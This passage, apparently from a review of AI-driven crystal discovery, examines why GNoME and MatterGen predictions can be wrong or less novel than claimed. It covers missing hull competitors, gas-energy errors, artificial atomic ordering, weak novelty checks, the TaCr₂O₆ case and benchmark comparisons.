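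Surviving the recheck isn't conclusive either, since both calculations leave out entropy. The r²SCAN hull may also lack competitors that the PBE hull includes. *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts* (2026) examines this for 22,756 known materials and finds that r²SCAN coverage of the older entries varied strongly with chemistry and was lowest for oxides. Materials Project's *database versions* page reports 117,000 GNoME materials computed with r²SCAN, while the recomputation of the database's other materials had reached only about 26%. Until that work is finished, some new crystals will be compared with fewer competitors in r²SCAN than in PBE.

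### Competitors missing from the hull

Even with exact energies, a stability prediction can be wrong, because the hull contains only phases that someone has computed. In the earlier A–B example, A₃B was on the hull at −0.28 eV/atom. Suppose that energy is exact, but a researcher now finds a new arrangement of A₂B at −0.40 eV/atom, well below the A₂B crystal considered before. Four atoms of A₃B can separate into one atom of pure A and one unit of the new A₂B, whose three atoms contribute −1.20 eV. The mixture averages −0.30 eV/atom, which puts A₃B 20 meV/atom above the hull.

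A computing error can make a crystal look more or less stable than it is, but a missing competitor can only make it look more stable, because adding a phase either lowers the hull or leaves it unchanged. If the energies are right, later discoveries can therefore move a crystal off the hull but never onto it. Merchant and colleagues acknowledge that future discoveries could displace GNoME's crystals, just as GNoME displaced at least 5,000 earlier entries.

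In Matbench Discovery's test set, about 33,000 WBM crystals lie on or below the Materials Project hull, but only about 20,000 remain on the hull once the WBM crystals also compete with one another. The benchmark keeps the Materials Project hull because otherwise each new crystal could change the result for an earlier one. Riebesell and colleagues accept that this choice may overstate how well the models perform.

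Kang and colleagues used ORB v3 to rank 8,000 new candidates and ran DFT on the top 100. The forecast was that 99.9 ± 0.3 would be stable, and DFT found 98. They attribute the shortfall to ranking with a single model, which concentrates that model's errors in the shortlist. When they added the phases in Alexandria to the hull, only 52 of the 100 remained stable. Missing competitors therefore produced 46 false positives on this shortlist, and the model's errors produced two. In one of their random samples, adding the same phases cut the stable share from 5.8% to 1.7%. As models improve, gaps in the hull are likely to account for a growing share of the mistakes.

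Alexandria's hull is also incomplete. It contained 115,535 compounds when *Developments and applications of the OPTIMADE API for materials discovery* (2024) described it, and about 175,000 by the time of *AI-Driven Expansion and Application of the Alexandria Database* (2025). The gaps are probably largest for compounds of many elements, because researchers have computed a smaller share of their possible competitors. Training that rewards a low hull distance can push a generator towards these compounds.

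Merchant and colleagues argue that GNoME's crystals do more than fill gaps in the hull, because the four-element crystals lie below their competitors by margins similar to those of four-element compounds in the Materials Project. This is reassuring up to a point, since a crystal 100 meV/atom below its competitors will remain stable through more discoveries than one 5 meV/atom below. But the margins depend on which competitors are known, and they could shrink for both groups as researchers compute more compounds.

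A competitor can also be present with the wrong energy. GNoME normally runs DFT on only one structure for each composition, so it may miss a more stable arrangement of the same atoms. Its calculations also start with all magnetic atoms aligned, because trying other arrangements would take too much computing. If a competitor's true ground state has a different magnetic order, its computed energy may be too high, which makes the candidate look more stable than it is. Relaxations can also stop at too high an energy. When Kang and colleagues repeated the relaxation of 461 candidates from other starting points, the estimated stable share of their random candidates rose by 0.7 percentage points. This kind of error hides real stability when it affects a candidate, but it creates false stability when it affects a competitor.

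### TbSmF₃₀ and the excess of fluorine

Systematic errors are easier to recognize when they produce strange chemistry. Cheetham and Seshadri looked through the first 250 entries of GNoME Explorer, a public selection of the predictions, and found TbSmF₃₀, a compound of terbium, samarium and fluorine. Each metal atom usually gives up three electrons and each fluorine atom takes one, so the two metal atoms should bind six fluorine atoms, not 30. In the predicted structure, many of the extra fluorine atoms pair up as F₂, the molecule in fluorine gas. Some of these molecules are isolated, and others link the clusters around the metal atoms. Cheetham and Seshadri know of no fluoride with either feature and consider the structure highly improbable at ordinary pressure.

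They found other compositions with far too many negative ions and suggest a possible common cause, the difficulty of assigning the right energy to a component that is normally a gas. The obvious competitor to TbSmF₃₀ is a mixture of TbF₃, SmF₃ and fluorine gas:

TbSmF₃₀ → TbF₃ + SmF₃ + 12 F₂

The comparison therefore depends heavily on the energy assigned to the gas. For illustration, if that value were too high by 0.1 eV per fluorine atom, the error would apply to the 24 surplus atoms out of 32 and make TbSmF₃₀ look 75 meV/atom more stable than it is. Nobody has established the actual size of the error here, but errors that cancel well between two solid fluorides may not cancel between a solid and a gas.

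Unlike a random error, this one would favour every composition with surplus fluorine, and more strongly as the surplus grows, so a search for low energies would repeatedly find such compositions. Cheetham and Seshadri picked out striking cases by eye, so their examples don't show how common the problem is in the full list.

A simple check that electric charges balance would have excluded TbSmF₃₀. Merchant and colleagues required balanced charges in early experiments with partial substitution, but dropped the rule to get more candidates. They also loosened it for the formulas they tested without a known structure, since a strict version excludes real compounds such as Li₁₅Si₄. Without a strict rule, the computed energy becomes the main safeguard against impossible formulas, even when that energy is wrong.

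## Why perfectly ordered predictions come out disordered

TbSmF₃₀ is improbable for its ordering as well as its surplus fluorine. The prediction places terbium and samarium on separate positions, in a pattern that repeats exactly across the crystal. Cheetham and Seshadri found this kind of ordering throughout GNoME's predictions. In most cases, they expect a real sample to show site disorder, with similar metals sharing positions at random. If they are right, the computed energy may be accurate, but it belongs to an ordered crystal that doesn't form.

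Antypov, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Classification and statistical analysis of structural disorder in crystalline materials*, found disorder in about half of the entries in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main record of experimentally determined inorganic crystals. The most common kind is shared positions, where different elements occupy the same position in the structure. Some of these crystals have partly empty positions, or atoms spread over several nearby points.

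### Why the calculation returns an ordered crystal

X-ray diffraction averages over a huge number of unit cells, so an experimenter can report a position as half terbium and half samarium. But a standard DFT calculation needs a definite atom at every position, as Peng and Zhong (2026) explain in *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials*. The calculation repeats this cell endlessly, so the modeled crystal is necessarily ordered.

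The calculation for TbSmSeO₂, another GNoME prediction, uses a cell of five atoms, including one terbium and one samarium. The two metal positions are equivalent, so swapping the two metals gives the same crystal. The cell therefore allows only one arrangement, which repeats as alternating layers of terbium and samarium.

A larger cell would allow irregular arrangements, but their number grows very quickly with the size of the cell. There are 12,870 ways to fill 16 metal positions with equal numbers of two metals, and about 600 million ways to fill 32, although symmetry makes many of them equivalent. A search through millions of compositions can't compute every arrangement of each one. Even if it compared a few, it would keep the one with the lowest energy, because having many possible arrangements doesn't make a crystal more stable at absolute zero. Merchant and colleagues list configurational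 entropy, which measures the number of these arrangements, among the open problems in applying GNoME's predictions.

### What mixing is worth in TbSmSeO₂

Terbium and samarium ions carry the same charge here, and their radii are 0.92 and 0.96 Å, so exchanging them should change the energy very little. Suppose that it changes nothing. A crystal with N metal positions, half of them holding each metal, then has roughly 2ᴺ equally likely arrangements. Its configurational entropy is k ln(2ᴺ), or k ln 2 per position, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At a furnace temperature of 1,000 °C (1,273 K), this lowers the Gibbs energy by

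kT ln 2 = 0.0862 meV/K × 1,273 K × 0.693 ≈ 76 meV per mixed position

Two of the five atoms in TbSmSeO₂ sit on mixed positions, so the gain is 2/5 × 76, or about 30 meV/atom.

The disordered crystal is more stable if losing the order raises the energy by less than this. The hull gives a rough estimate of that increase. The natural competitors of TbSmSeO₂ are Tb₂SeO₂ and Sm₂SeO₂. If these mix at random with no change in energy, the disordered crystal has the same energy as the two separate compounds, so the ordered crystal's margin below them is the energy needed to disorder it. With a margin of 10 meV/atom, perfect order would be more stable than complete disorder only below about 145 °C.

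Many predicted margins are smaller than 30 meV/atom. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) selected 34 three-element compounds from public databases for laboratory tests. In the Open Quantum Materials Database, 27 of them are lower in energy than their competitors, 23 of these by less than 30 meV/atom. The entropy gain differs between compounds, so 30 meV/atom isn't a threshold for all of them, but the omitted entropy term can be as large as the margin.

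At room temperature, the entropy of mixing lowers the free energy of disordered TbSmSeO₂ by only about 7 meV/atom, so the ordered form could be more stable. But atoms diffuse very slowly in a cold solid, so a sample that forms disordered in the furnace can stay disordered after cooling.

The 30 meV/atom is an upper bound for half-and-half mixing at this temperature, because it assumes that every arrangement of the atoms has the same energy. In real crystals, some arrangements of neighbouring atoms have lower energy than others. These differences can produce short-range order (local patterns that don't extend through the whole crystal), which reduces the entropy. Antypov and colleagues treat entropies calculated from average crystal structures as upper bounds for the same reason. If the energy differences are large enough, the crystal orders even in the furnace.

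### How artificial ordering lowers symmetry

Crystallographers classify crystals by space group, the set of operations, such as rotations and reflections, that leave the structure unchanged. One operation, inversion, moves an atom at (x, y, z) to (−x, −y, −z). The known compound La₂SeO₂ has inversion symmetry because inversion moves each lanthanum atom to the position of another. In the predicted TbSmSeO₂, inversion would move terbium to a samarium position, so the structure lacks this symmetry. If the two metals shared both positions at random, the positions would have the same average contents and the crystal would regain inversion symmetry.

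The ordered version of a disordered "parent" crystal keeps only some of the parent's symmetry operations, so its space group is a subgroup of the parent's. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (Yamazaki, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this relationship to link ordered crystals to their disordered parents.

The effect is visible across GNoME's output. Cheetham and Seshadri counted how many of 384,870 entries fall in each space group. The four most common groups (Pm, P1, Amm2 and Cm) all lack inversion symmetry, and together they account for about 34% of the entries. In the ICSD, only one of the 24 most common space groups lacks inversion symmetry, and it accounts for 1% of structures. The two most common groups in the ICSD, Pnma and P2₁/c, each account for about 8% of its structures, but they make up only 1.6% and 0.7% of GNoME's.

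Cheetham and Seshadri attribute the difference mainly to artificial ordering. They also considered whether it arises because many real compounds lose symmetry on cooling, but found no sign of this in the entries they examined. GNoME's search method probably contributes too, because partial substitution changes only some of an element's atoms, which often lowers the symmetry before any energy calculation. The count is strong evidence that GNoME's crystals differ from the ones chemists usually make, but it can't show how many would be disordered, because some real compounds have ordered structures with low symmetry.

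A stability filter doesn't remove these structures. P1, the space group whose only symmetry is the repetition of the cell, accounts for under 1% of ICSD structures but nearly half of the output of some generators. Yamazaki and colleagues took P1 crystals from two generators, MatterGen and MiAD, that appeared to be ordered versions of known disordered compounds. After DFT relaxation, roughly 80–90% of them lay within 100 meV/atom of the hull.

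### Estimating how many predictions are affected

In *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, Jakob, Walsh and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to predict the probability of site disorder from a chemical formula. The network takes the elements as input in order of electronegativity and weights each by its share of the formula. The researchers started with ICSD structures measured at room temperature and normal pressure, and removed those whose disorder comes from partly filled positions. Of the remaining 118,684 structures, 35% had elements sharing positions. They trained the network on 60% of the data and kept 30% for testing.

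The classifier correctly classified 90% of the test set. Labelling every compound as ordered would score 65%, and a simpler method that uses only the pair of elements most prone to mixing scores 75%.

| Collection | Share with site disorder | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| ICSD, after the selection above | 35% | Experimental structures |
| Materials Project, without its ICSD compounds | 39–47% | Classifier |
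| GNoME | 80–84% | Classifier |

The lower estimates count only compositions with a predicted probability of disorder above 70%, and the upper estimates use a threshold of 50%. At the 70% threshold, the classifier wrongly labels just under 5% of the ordered compounds in the ICSD test set as disordered.

If the 5% false-alarm rate also held for GNoME, false alarms would explain very little of the result. For half of GNoME's entries to be ordered, the classifier would have to wrongly flag at least 60% of that half as disordered. But GNoME's compositions differ greatly from the training data, and Jakob and colleagues warn that this makes the estimate considerably uncertain. The 90% accuracy may also be too high, since a random split can put the same or nearly the same composition in both the training and test sets.

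Cheetham and Seshadri's analysis of ten random GNoME entries suggested artificial ordering in all of them, and the classifier flagged nine. It flagged 16 of 23 compounds with known disordered forms from the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory. It also flagged TaCr₂O₆, a MatterGen proposal that had tantalum and chromium sharing positions when synthesized. None of these outside checks includes a compound known to be ordered, so they can't be used to measure how often the classifier wrongly flags ordered compounds.

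The compounds that Di Gianluca and colleagues attempted are a better test, because they chose many of them without using the classifier. Among those, the three that formed an ordered structure predicted to be stable had disorder probabilities of 20% or less. Ten others matched a disordered version of the predicted structure, as far as the X-ray data could show, and nine of these had probabilities above 50%. This is a small sample of three-element metallic compounds, but it suggests that the classifier works on new predictions too. Most of GNoME's entries are probably prone to site disorder, even if the true share differs considerably from 80%.

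Yamazaki and colleagues report a much lower figure, but for a different quantity. In a sample of 50,000 GNoME crystals, only 0.73% had a disordered parent already in the ICSD. This is a lower bound, because it misses any disordered compound that nobody has yet made and recorded.

### Why combinations of similar metals are most exposed

Elements share positions most readily when they are chemically similar. In the ICSD, Jakob and colleagues found that rare-earth metals mix especially often, while positive ions almost never mix with negative ones. Partial substitution tends to put similar elements into the same crystal because it uses a model of which elements replace one another in known compounds. One result is TbHo₂Tm₉Co₄, in which GNoME assigns three rare-earth metals to separate positions.

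Adding more metals increases the entropy of mixing and usually reduces the energy gained from ordering. In *Unavoidable disorder and entropy in multi-component systems*, Toher, Oses and colleagues (2019) used a large database of computed metal alloys to calculate this energy gain, which is how far the best ordered compound of each combination of metals lies below the hull of compounds with fewer elements. The average gain was 181 meV/atom for two metals, 7 for three and less than 0.1 for four. Even at room temperature, ideal mixing of three metals lowers the free energy by about 10 meV/atom more than ideal mixing of two, which exceeds the average gain of 7 from ordering three.

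These averages count a combination as zero if it forms no new ordered compound, and only 0.3% of the four-metal combinations formed one. The averages mainly show that such compounds are rare, and a search may find the exceptions. The database probably missed some compounds, because it held only about three computed structures per four-metal combination, compared with about 200 per pair. Ten of the four-metal combinations had gains above 100 meV/atom, so a few of these compounds could resist disorder even at high temperatures.

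Experimentally known compounds follow a similar trend. Antypov and colleagues found that about half of compounds with three elements were disordered, as were most with four and all with 11 or more. But the average entropy per atom rose only slightly with the number of elements. Real compounds with more elements tend to have more kinds of position, rather than more elements mixed on each. The number of elements therefore matters less than how many of them can occupy the same kind of position. In an oxide of several metals, for instance, the oxygen atoms keep their own positions and only the metals mix.

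GNoME expanded most among compositions prone to disorder. Merchant and colleagues highlight large gains in crystals with more than four elements, which earlier searches had found difficult. *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts* reports that about a third of the 554,054 entries in a later release have five or more elements. It also cites Liu and Meng's finding that metals make up over 60% of GNoME.

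GNoME's rule against repeating compositions from the Materials Project and the Open Quantum Materials Database may have made the problem worse. Jakob and colleagues note that both databases started from the ordered structures in the ICSD. The rule therefore excludes many compositions known to form ordered crystals but can keep those known only in disordered form. The search also moves towards compounds of many similar metals, where leaving out entropy causes larger errors. This resembles the extremal Goodhart effect, in which optimization reaches cases where the proxy is no longer a good guide to the goal.

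### When compounds order, and when disorder is useful

A compound with a high disorder score may still order. The classifier uses only the formula, but how the atoms arrange themselves also depends on the structure and on how the sample was heated and cooled. Adding structural information improved its accuracy slightly. Its training data also included very few compounds of actinium and related elements, which appear in thousands of GNoME's entries. On the other hand, the classifier doesn't account for disorder from partly filled positions, so it could underestimate the total.

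A crystal can also be partly ordered. In the YAl₃Cu₂ that Di Gianluca and colleagues made, aluminium and copper mostly occupied their predicted positions. Its order parameter was 0.7, on a scale from 0 (random) to 1 (perfectly ordered). Peng and Zhong point out that even some alloys of many elements form highly ordered crystals.

Disordered compounds can still be useful. Disordered rock salts are candidate battery cathodes, and disorder among lithium positions can help ions move through a solid. Jakob and colleagues add that calculations on the ordered form can still give a rough estimate of a disordered material's properties. However, the estimate can be badly wrong. Researchers identified LiMoN₂ as a promising superconductor in a computational search, but later found that disorder in its atomic positions spoils the predicted behaviour.

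Some newer generators can represent disorder directly. *EP-Flow* (2026) gives each position a set of occupancies that add up to one and treats empty space as an extra element. Checking the stability of a disordered crystal still takes more than one standard DFT calculation, because its energy is an average over many arrangements of atoms.

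## How automatic novelty checks differ from a chemist's judgement

A generator that proposes an ordered version of a known disordered compound can get credit for a discovery that chemists made decades ago. Programs check for novelty by searching databases, and may find no match for the ordered version. A chemist asks whether the crystal is more than a small variation on a known one, which is harder to automate.

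### What a program counts as new

*Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals* (Szymanski and Bartel, 2025) uses a typical novelty check. For each generated crystal, a program looks up every Materials Project entry with the same composition, and a structure-matching tool compares the crystal with each one. Two structures count as the same if their cells have similar side lengths and angles that differ by no more than 10°, and their atoms line up to within 40% of a typical atomic spacing. If no entry matches, the crystal counts as novel.

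These tolerances are loose, so a slightly distorted copy of a known crystal should still match the original. But if the database has no entry with the same composition, the program has nothing to compare the crystal with, so replacing one element in a known compound is often enough to pass. For example, GNoME predicted the arsenate K₃Nd(AsO₄)₂. Arsenates often have the same structures as phosphates, and chemists had described K₃Nd(PO₄)₂ as a laser material in 1976. The phosphate's cell is about 3% shorter on each side, and Cheetham and Seshadri consider the two structures virtually identical apart from the prediction's lower symmetry.

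GNoME's novelty rule compares only compositions. Merchant and colleagues chose it because structure-matching tools can fail to recognize similar structures, which would let near-copies of known crystals into the results. The rule excludes near-copies with the same formula, but it counts any known structure with a new combination of elements as new.

Artificial orderings pass for the same reason. GNoME lists a compound of actinium, erbium and boron as Ac(ErB₈)₃, a formula new to the databases. A chemist who rewrites it as AcEr₃(B₆)₄ will recognize a hexaboride, a common family whose best-known member, LaB₆, has a cubic cell about 4.1 Å wide. The predicted structure is a stack of hexaboride cells with the metals sorted into layers, one of actinium followed by three of erbium, so the pattern repeats only every 16.5 Å along the stack.

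The reference database can also be incomplete. Zeni and colleagues, who developed MatterGen, tried and failed to make Cr₂MoO₆, which their check had labelled novel. A referee then pointed to a 1978 paper reporting its synthesis at high pressure. They replied that the ICSD doesn't list the compound, so their reference set didn't contain it either.

### Ten random entries from GNoME

Cheetham and Seshadri picked ten entries at random from GNoME's list of stable structures and checked by hand whether each was already in the ICSD. They found a counterpart for all ten, usually with higher symmetry than the predicted structure.

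The least recognizable formula they worked through was Hf₄Ir₈N₄NbZr₁₁. Hafnium and zirconium are two of the most similar elements in the periodic table, so they would almost certainly share positions. In a compound with this much metal, niobium would probably join them. Hafnium, zirconium and niobium together account for 4 + 11 + 1 = 16 atoms, alongside 8 of iridium and 4 of nitrogen, a ratio of 4:2:1. A search of the ICSD for zirconium, iridium and nitrogen finds Zr₄Ir₂N, which chemists reported in 1967.

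Apart from a slight distortion, the predicted structure matches that of the known compound, although their cells differ. The known compound has a cubic cell with four times the volume of the predicted one, which has angles of 59.7°. A face-centred cubic crystal can also be described by a cell with equal sides, angles of exactly 60° and a quarter of the volume. The prediction would be a new structure only if zirconium, hafnium and niobium each occupied its own set of positions.

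Matching other entries to known materials required different knowledge. Ac₄P₈S₂₈Tl₈ matches a known compound of lanthanum, rubidium, phosphorus and sulfur, because actinium behaves like lanthanum and a thallium ion is about the size of a rubidium ion. Ga₂Nb₂₀Os₈ was the only entry with the same space group as its counterpart, a sigma phase (a common alloy structure with five kinds of metal position). Cheetham and Seshadri call it impressive that the search could find new compositions with this structure.

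This kind of check has no fixed rule for how many substitutions a chemist may make before two compounds stop being relatives. A chemist can therefore notice more than the software does, but the judgement is harder to repeat. Ten entries are also a small sample, and Cheetham and Seshadri expect the full list to contain some strikingly novel compounds, although they hadn't found any.

### How GNoME can also have 45,500 new prototypes

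Merchant and colleagues report that GNoME's stable crystals include more than 45,500 new prototypes, compared with 8,000 in the Materials Project. They counted the prototypes with XtalFinder, which groups crystals by structural pattern, regardless of the elements they contain.

Both results can be correct because they are counts of different things. In Zr₄Ir₂N, zirconium fills certain kinds of position. If zirconium, hafnium and niobium divide those positions among themselves, the structure has more kinds of position and less symmetry, so the program counts a new prototype, and a different division gives another. The program would also count a hexaboride with one actinium cell for every three erbium cells separately from one with a ratio of one to two, although a chemist would call both hexaborides.

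Merchant and colleagues correctly argue that the new prototypes could not have come from replacing whole elements or filling in known prototypes. But the same is true of artificial orderings, which partial substitution readily produces. The 45,500 figure is a count of distinct ordered patterns. Merging similar metals before counting would better show how many structure types are new.

The ten-entry check can't establish by itself whether the 45,500 prototypes are new structure types. Each new prototype has at least one crystal, so crystals with new prototypes make up at least 12% of the list. Even if that 12% were all new by a chemist's standard, a random draw of ten would include none of them about 28% of the time. The stronger reason to doubt the 45,500 as a count of new structure types is that artificial ordering appears to be common across GNoME's output.

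### TaCr₂O₆ and a compound from 1971

Zeni and colleagues used their model, MatterGen, to generate crystals with a target bulk modulus of 200 GPa, and had a laboratory make one of them, TaCr₂O₆. In the product, tantalum and chromium atoms shared positions at random. They described it as a disordered form of a novel material. Its formula can also be written Ta₁/₃Cr₂/₃O₂.

In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, Juelsholt (2026) identifies the product as Ta₁/₂Cr₁/₂O₂, a disordered compound that chemists first reported in 1971 and whose structure another group solved in 1972. The product and the known compound both have the structure of rutile, a form of titanium dioxide, and their cell lengths agree to within about 0.6%. The published oxygen positions look different only because the two teams oriented the cell differently. After a 90° rotation, the positions agree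 to within measurement error.

Juelsholt also refitted the MatterGen team's X-ray data and got a composition of Ta₀.₄₃Cr₀.₅₇O₂, slightly closer to the 1971 compound than to the prediction. The original fit had set the atoms' vibrations to zero, which is physically impossible and distorts the estimated composition. The new estimate is also uncertain because it depends on a correction for the X-ray instrument, whose details Zeni and colleagues did not describe.

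Juelsholt accepts that nobody had reported the exact composition Ta₁/₃Cr₂/₃O₂ (equivalent to TaCr₂O₆). But tantalum and chromium form a solid solution in this structure, a continuous series in which tantalum can make up anywhere from 0% to about 65% of the metal atoms. Such a series contains endless possible ratios, and picking an unreported one is the easiest way to get a new composition. Juelsholt would count a new ratio as an important discovery if nobody had explored that part of the series, or if the exact ratio improved a property. TaCr₂O₆ meets neither condition. The earlier compound has a higher bulk modulus, 181 GPa against 169 GPa for the MatterGen sample.

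This standard seems right, although Juelsholt's subtitle overstates the case a little by claiming that MatterGen predicts compounds from its training dataset. The training data contained three ordered versions of the earlier compound under the formula TaCrO₄, and the reference set used for the novelty check contained the disordered one. MatterGen's proposal, TaCr₂O₆, has a neighbouring composition, so it is not a copy. A check that begins by looking up the formula would never compare the two. The MatterGen team used a more elaborate check, which still failed to match them, perhaps because, as Juelsholt suggests, it has trouble recognising the same structure when it is described with different unit cells.

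The case doesn't show how often this happens. The only previously reported compounds Juelsholt could identify among MatterGen's other public proposals were some iron-based oxides, which Zeni and colleagues had already said were probably ordered versions of disordered rock salts.

### Searching for disordered parents

Yamazaki and colleagues have automated part of what Cheetham and Seshadri did by hand. Their program labels each crystal with its space group, the kinds of position its atoms occupy and the elements on each. For an ordered crystal, it works out which more symmetrical, disordered structures would result if elements on separate positions shared the same kind of position, then searches the ICSD for them. For example, it matches an ordered Cu₂GeS₃ to a known cubic compound in which copper and germanium mix. The program groups crystals with the same disordered parent into one family,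 even if the proportions of their elements differ.

The team tested the program on 35 compounds that the A-Lab had reported making. The program found disordered parents for 21 of them, including three for which earlier researchers had suspected a parent but not identified one.

Among ten generators trained on MP-20, the share of crystals with a known disordered parent ranged from 3.4% for WyFormer to 14.2% for MiAD, with MatterGen at 6.9%. The share was 3.4% to 4.5% for the three generators that build crystals from symmetry-related positions, and 4.2% to 14.2% for those that place every atom individually. Building in symmetry seems to lower the share, but the ranges overlap.

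A match doesn't prove that the ordered crystal can't exist. About 6% of the ordered structures in the ICSD also have a disordered parent there, and many of these compounds probably occur in both forms. The lack of a match doesn't prove novelty either, because the ICSD is incomplete and the program ignores disorder in which atoms spread over several nearby positions. The program works best for choosing which crystals a chemist should look at.

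### A comparison with ion exchange

If novelty means only that a crystal is missing from a database, older methods can also produce novel crystals. Szymanski and Bartel compared four generators with two simpler methods. Ion exchange applies ordinary element substitution, which GNoME also uses, to stable compounds from the Materials Project. Random enumeration puts random elements into known prototypes and keeps the formulas whose charges can balance. Szymanski and Bartel ran each method until it had produced 500 crystals that passed the novelty check, then used DFT to test their stability.

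| Method | Crystals that passed the novelty check | Stable share of the 500 | Median distance above the hull (meV/atom) | Share of the 500 with a new prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ion exchange | 72.4% | 9.2% | 85 | 0% |
| MatterGen | 91.8% | 3.0% | 188 | 7.2% |
| CrystaLLM | 98.2% | 2.4% | 442 | 1.0% |
| FTCP | 38.2% | 2.0% | 205 | 1.8% |
| CDVAE | 96.0% | 1.8% | 207 | 8.2% |
| Random enumeration | 98.6% | 1.4% | 409 | 0% |

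Ion exchange reproduced known crystals more often than MatterGen did, but a larger share of its total output was both novel and stable (about 6.7%, compared with 2.8%). Yet ion exchange can never produce a new structure, and Szymanski and Bartel note that many of its products closely resemble known compounds. A score that combines stability with this kind of novelty therefore gives the highest rank to the method that departs least from known crystals.

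Ion exchange's lead over the generators depends on how researchers use them. When Szymanski and Bartel kept only crystals that the potential CHGNet predicted to be stable, the share that DFT confirmed rose to 22.4% for FTCP and 17.0% for CrystaLLM, ahead of ion exchange at 15.2%. MatterGen and CDVAE improved much less, possibly because their crystals are less like those in CHGNet's training data.

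The generators' distinctive contribution is crystals with new structural prototypes, but none of these crystals was stable in this test. The samples were too small for this to be strong evidence against new prototypes. MatterGen produced only 36 of them, and at its overall stability rate of 3.0%, there was about a one in three chance that none would be stable. The four generators together produced 91, and the corresponding chance was about 12%. Most of the 91 lie more than 100 meV/atom above the hull, as does most of the generators' other output.

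### Why MatterGen's published rate was 38%

MatterGen's published S.U.N. rate is about 38%, compared with 3.0% in Szymanski and Bartel's comparison. They attribute the gap mainly to the stability threshold, which is 100 meV/atom above the hull for the published rate and zero for theirs.

The threshold explains only part of the gap. With the looser limit, MatterGen's share in the comparison rises to 17.8%, and ion exchange's to 58.4%. The training data explains some of the rest, because Szymanski and Bartel used a version of MatterGen trained only on MP-20. Zeni and colleagues reported in an early draft that their larger training set raised the S.U.N. rate by a factor of 1.6, which suggests a rate of about 24% for the MP-20 version. They also used a larger reference hull, but that should have lowered their rate, so it can't explain the remaining difference.

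When a referee objected to the loose threshold, Zeni and colleagues replied that the energy at which a crystal becomes less stable than a glass varies from 50 to 900 meV/atom, depending on the chemistry. They added that a limit of zero would have excluded TaCr₂O₆, which they place 24 meV/atom above the hull. The first argument is reasonable, but the second is weaker because the compound that formed was disordered and the standard calculation describes an ordered crystal. They also pointed out that only 8.0% of their training crystals lie on the hull, so a generator that imitates them should not be expected to produce a much higher share.

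### How new a compound needs to be

A new composition in a known structure can still be a worthwhile discovery. Cheetham and Seshadri include such compounds among the important goals of their field and say that entirely new structure types are rare. Earlier searches by ion exchange found several hundred stable compositions with the perovskite structure alone. Cheetham and Seshadri also judge GNoME's overall compositions credible, which gives them confidence in the underlying approach. They object to the claim of an order-of-magnitude expansion in known stable materials because many of the entries are trivial adaptations of known compounds.

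Merchant and colleagues offer some evidence that their search finds materials other researchers later report. After they took their snapshot of the Materials Project, the database added 3,182 compositions. GNoME had found 2,202 of these, and its structure matched the database's for 91% of those. They also report that a manual check of newly discovered crystals supported their findings. But the Materials Project includes computed compounds, so the overlap doesn't show how many of the predictions a chemist would consider new.

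After a referee called the MatterGen team's original definition of novelty "certainly not enough", Zeni and colleagues agreed that novelty is hard to define. They added 117,700 disordered ICSD structures to their reference set, wrote a new matching program that uses rules of thumb about which elements can mix, and then recalculated their results. They also conceded that their definitions don't necessarily filter out the low-symmetry crystals that the hull calculation can favour. They wrote these replies before Juelsholt's paper appeared, and Juelsholt did not contact them before publishing it.

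Di Gianluca and colleagues made three predicted compounds that do pass a stricter test. Nobody had reported GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si or ZrPt₅Si before, and all three formed the predicted ordered structures.

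## What happens when predicted compounds are attempted in the laboratory

Those three compounds came from a test of 34 predictions. Other tests have ranged from no successes to 15 out of 16, although all started from compounds that calculations placed on or near the hull. Part of this variation comes from chemistry, because the energy above the hull does not account for how a solid forms. The rest depends on which compounds each team attempted, how they tried to make them and what they counted as a success.

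### Known compounds above the hull

*The thermodynamic scale of inorganic crystalline metastability* (Sun, Dacek and colleagues, 2016) measured how far 29,902 known phases from the ICSD lie above the hull, using computed energies from the Materials Project. About half (50.5%) were metastable. Among these, the median distance above the hull was 15 meV/atom, and 90% lay within 67 meV/atom. These two figures exclude the highest-energy fifth of the metastable entries, because a manual check suggested that those were mostly hypothetical structures or cells that DFT can't treat properly.

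The 50.5% figure counts structures, which makes the hull look less reliable than it is, because one composition can have several known structures but only one with the lowest energy. Bartel, Millican and colleagues (2018) counted compositions instead in *Physical descriptor for the Gibbs energy of inorganic crystalline solids* and estimated that about 34% are metastable. Some of these compounds may be stable and only appear metastable because of errors in DFT.

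For nitrides, Sun and colleagues found a much higher median of 63 meV/atom and a 90th percentile of 195, which they attribute to strong bonds that hold atoms in unfavourable arrangements. In later lecture slides, *Evaluating the synthesizability of metastable materials beyond the DFT convex hull*, Sun gives the example of copper nitride, Cu₃N, which is 200 meV/atom above the hull. Nitrogen gas barely reacts with copper because a triple bond holds the two nitrogen atoms in each molecule together. A plasma splits the molecules into single atoms, which react with the copper before they pair up again.

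Sun and colleagues propose that most metastable crystals are remnants, meaning that they were the most stable phase at some temperature, pressure or particle size and survived when the conditions changed, as diamond did. A temperature of about 1,000 K or a pressure of about 10 GPa can shift the relative energies of two phases by roughly 100 meV/atom, which would explain why known crystals rarely lie much further above the hull than that. On this view, a crystal that is not the most stable phase under any conditions may be impossible to make, even if it lies close to the hull.

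Sun and colleagues generated hypothetical structures for five common oxides, including zinc oxide and titanium dioxide. Many had energies in the same range as the known forms, but nobody had observed them. Because chemists and geologists have studied these oxides so thoroughly, Sun and colleagues think most of the missing forms can't be made. This argument is persuasive for zinc oxide but would be weak for a compound of four metals that nobody has tried to make.

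The energy of the glassy form gives a firmer upper limit on how high a crystal's energy can be if it is to be synthesized. Aykol and colleagues (2018), in *Thermodynamic limit for synthesis of metastable inorganic materials*, checked this limit against more than 700 polymorphs in 41 chemical systems and found that none of the known ones exceeded it. A crystal below the limit may still be impossible to make.

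### Stable compounds that don't form

Chemists usually make an inorganic solid by mixing powders and heating them. Sun explains that when three or more starting materials are present, they tend to react two at a time. Suppose the target is ABC. If A and B first combine into a very stable AB, that step releases most of the available energy, leaving little to drive the reaction of AB with C. Making BC first can leave more of the energy for its reaction with A.

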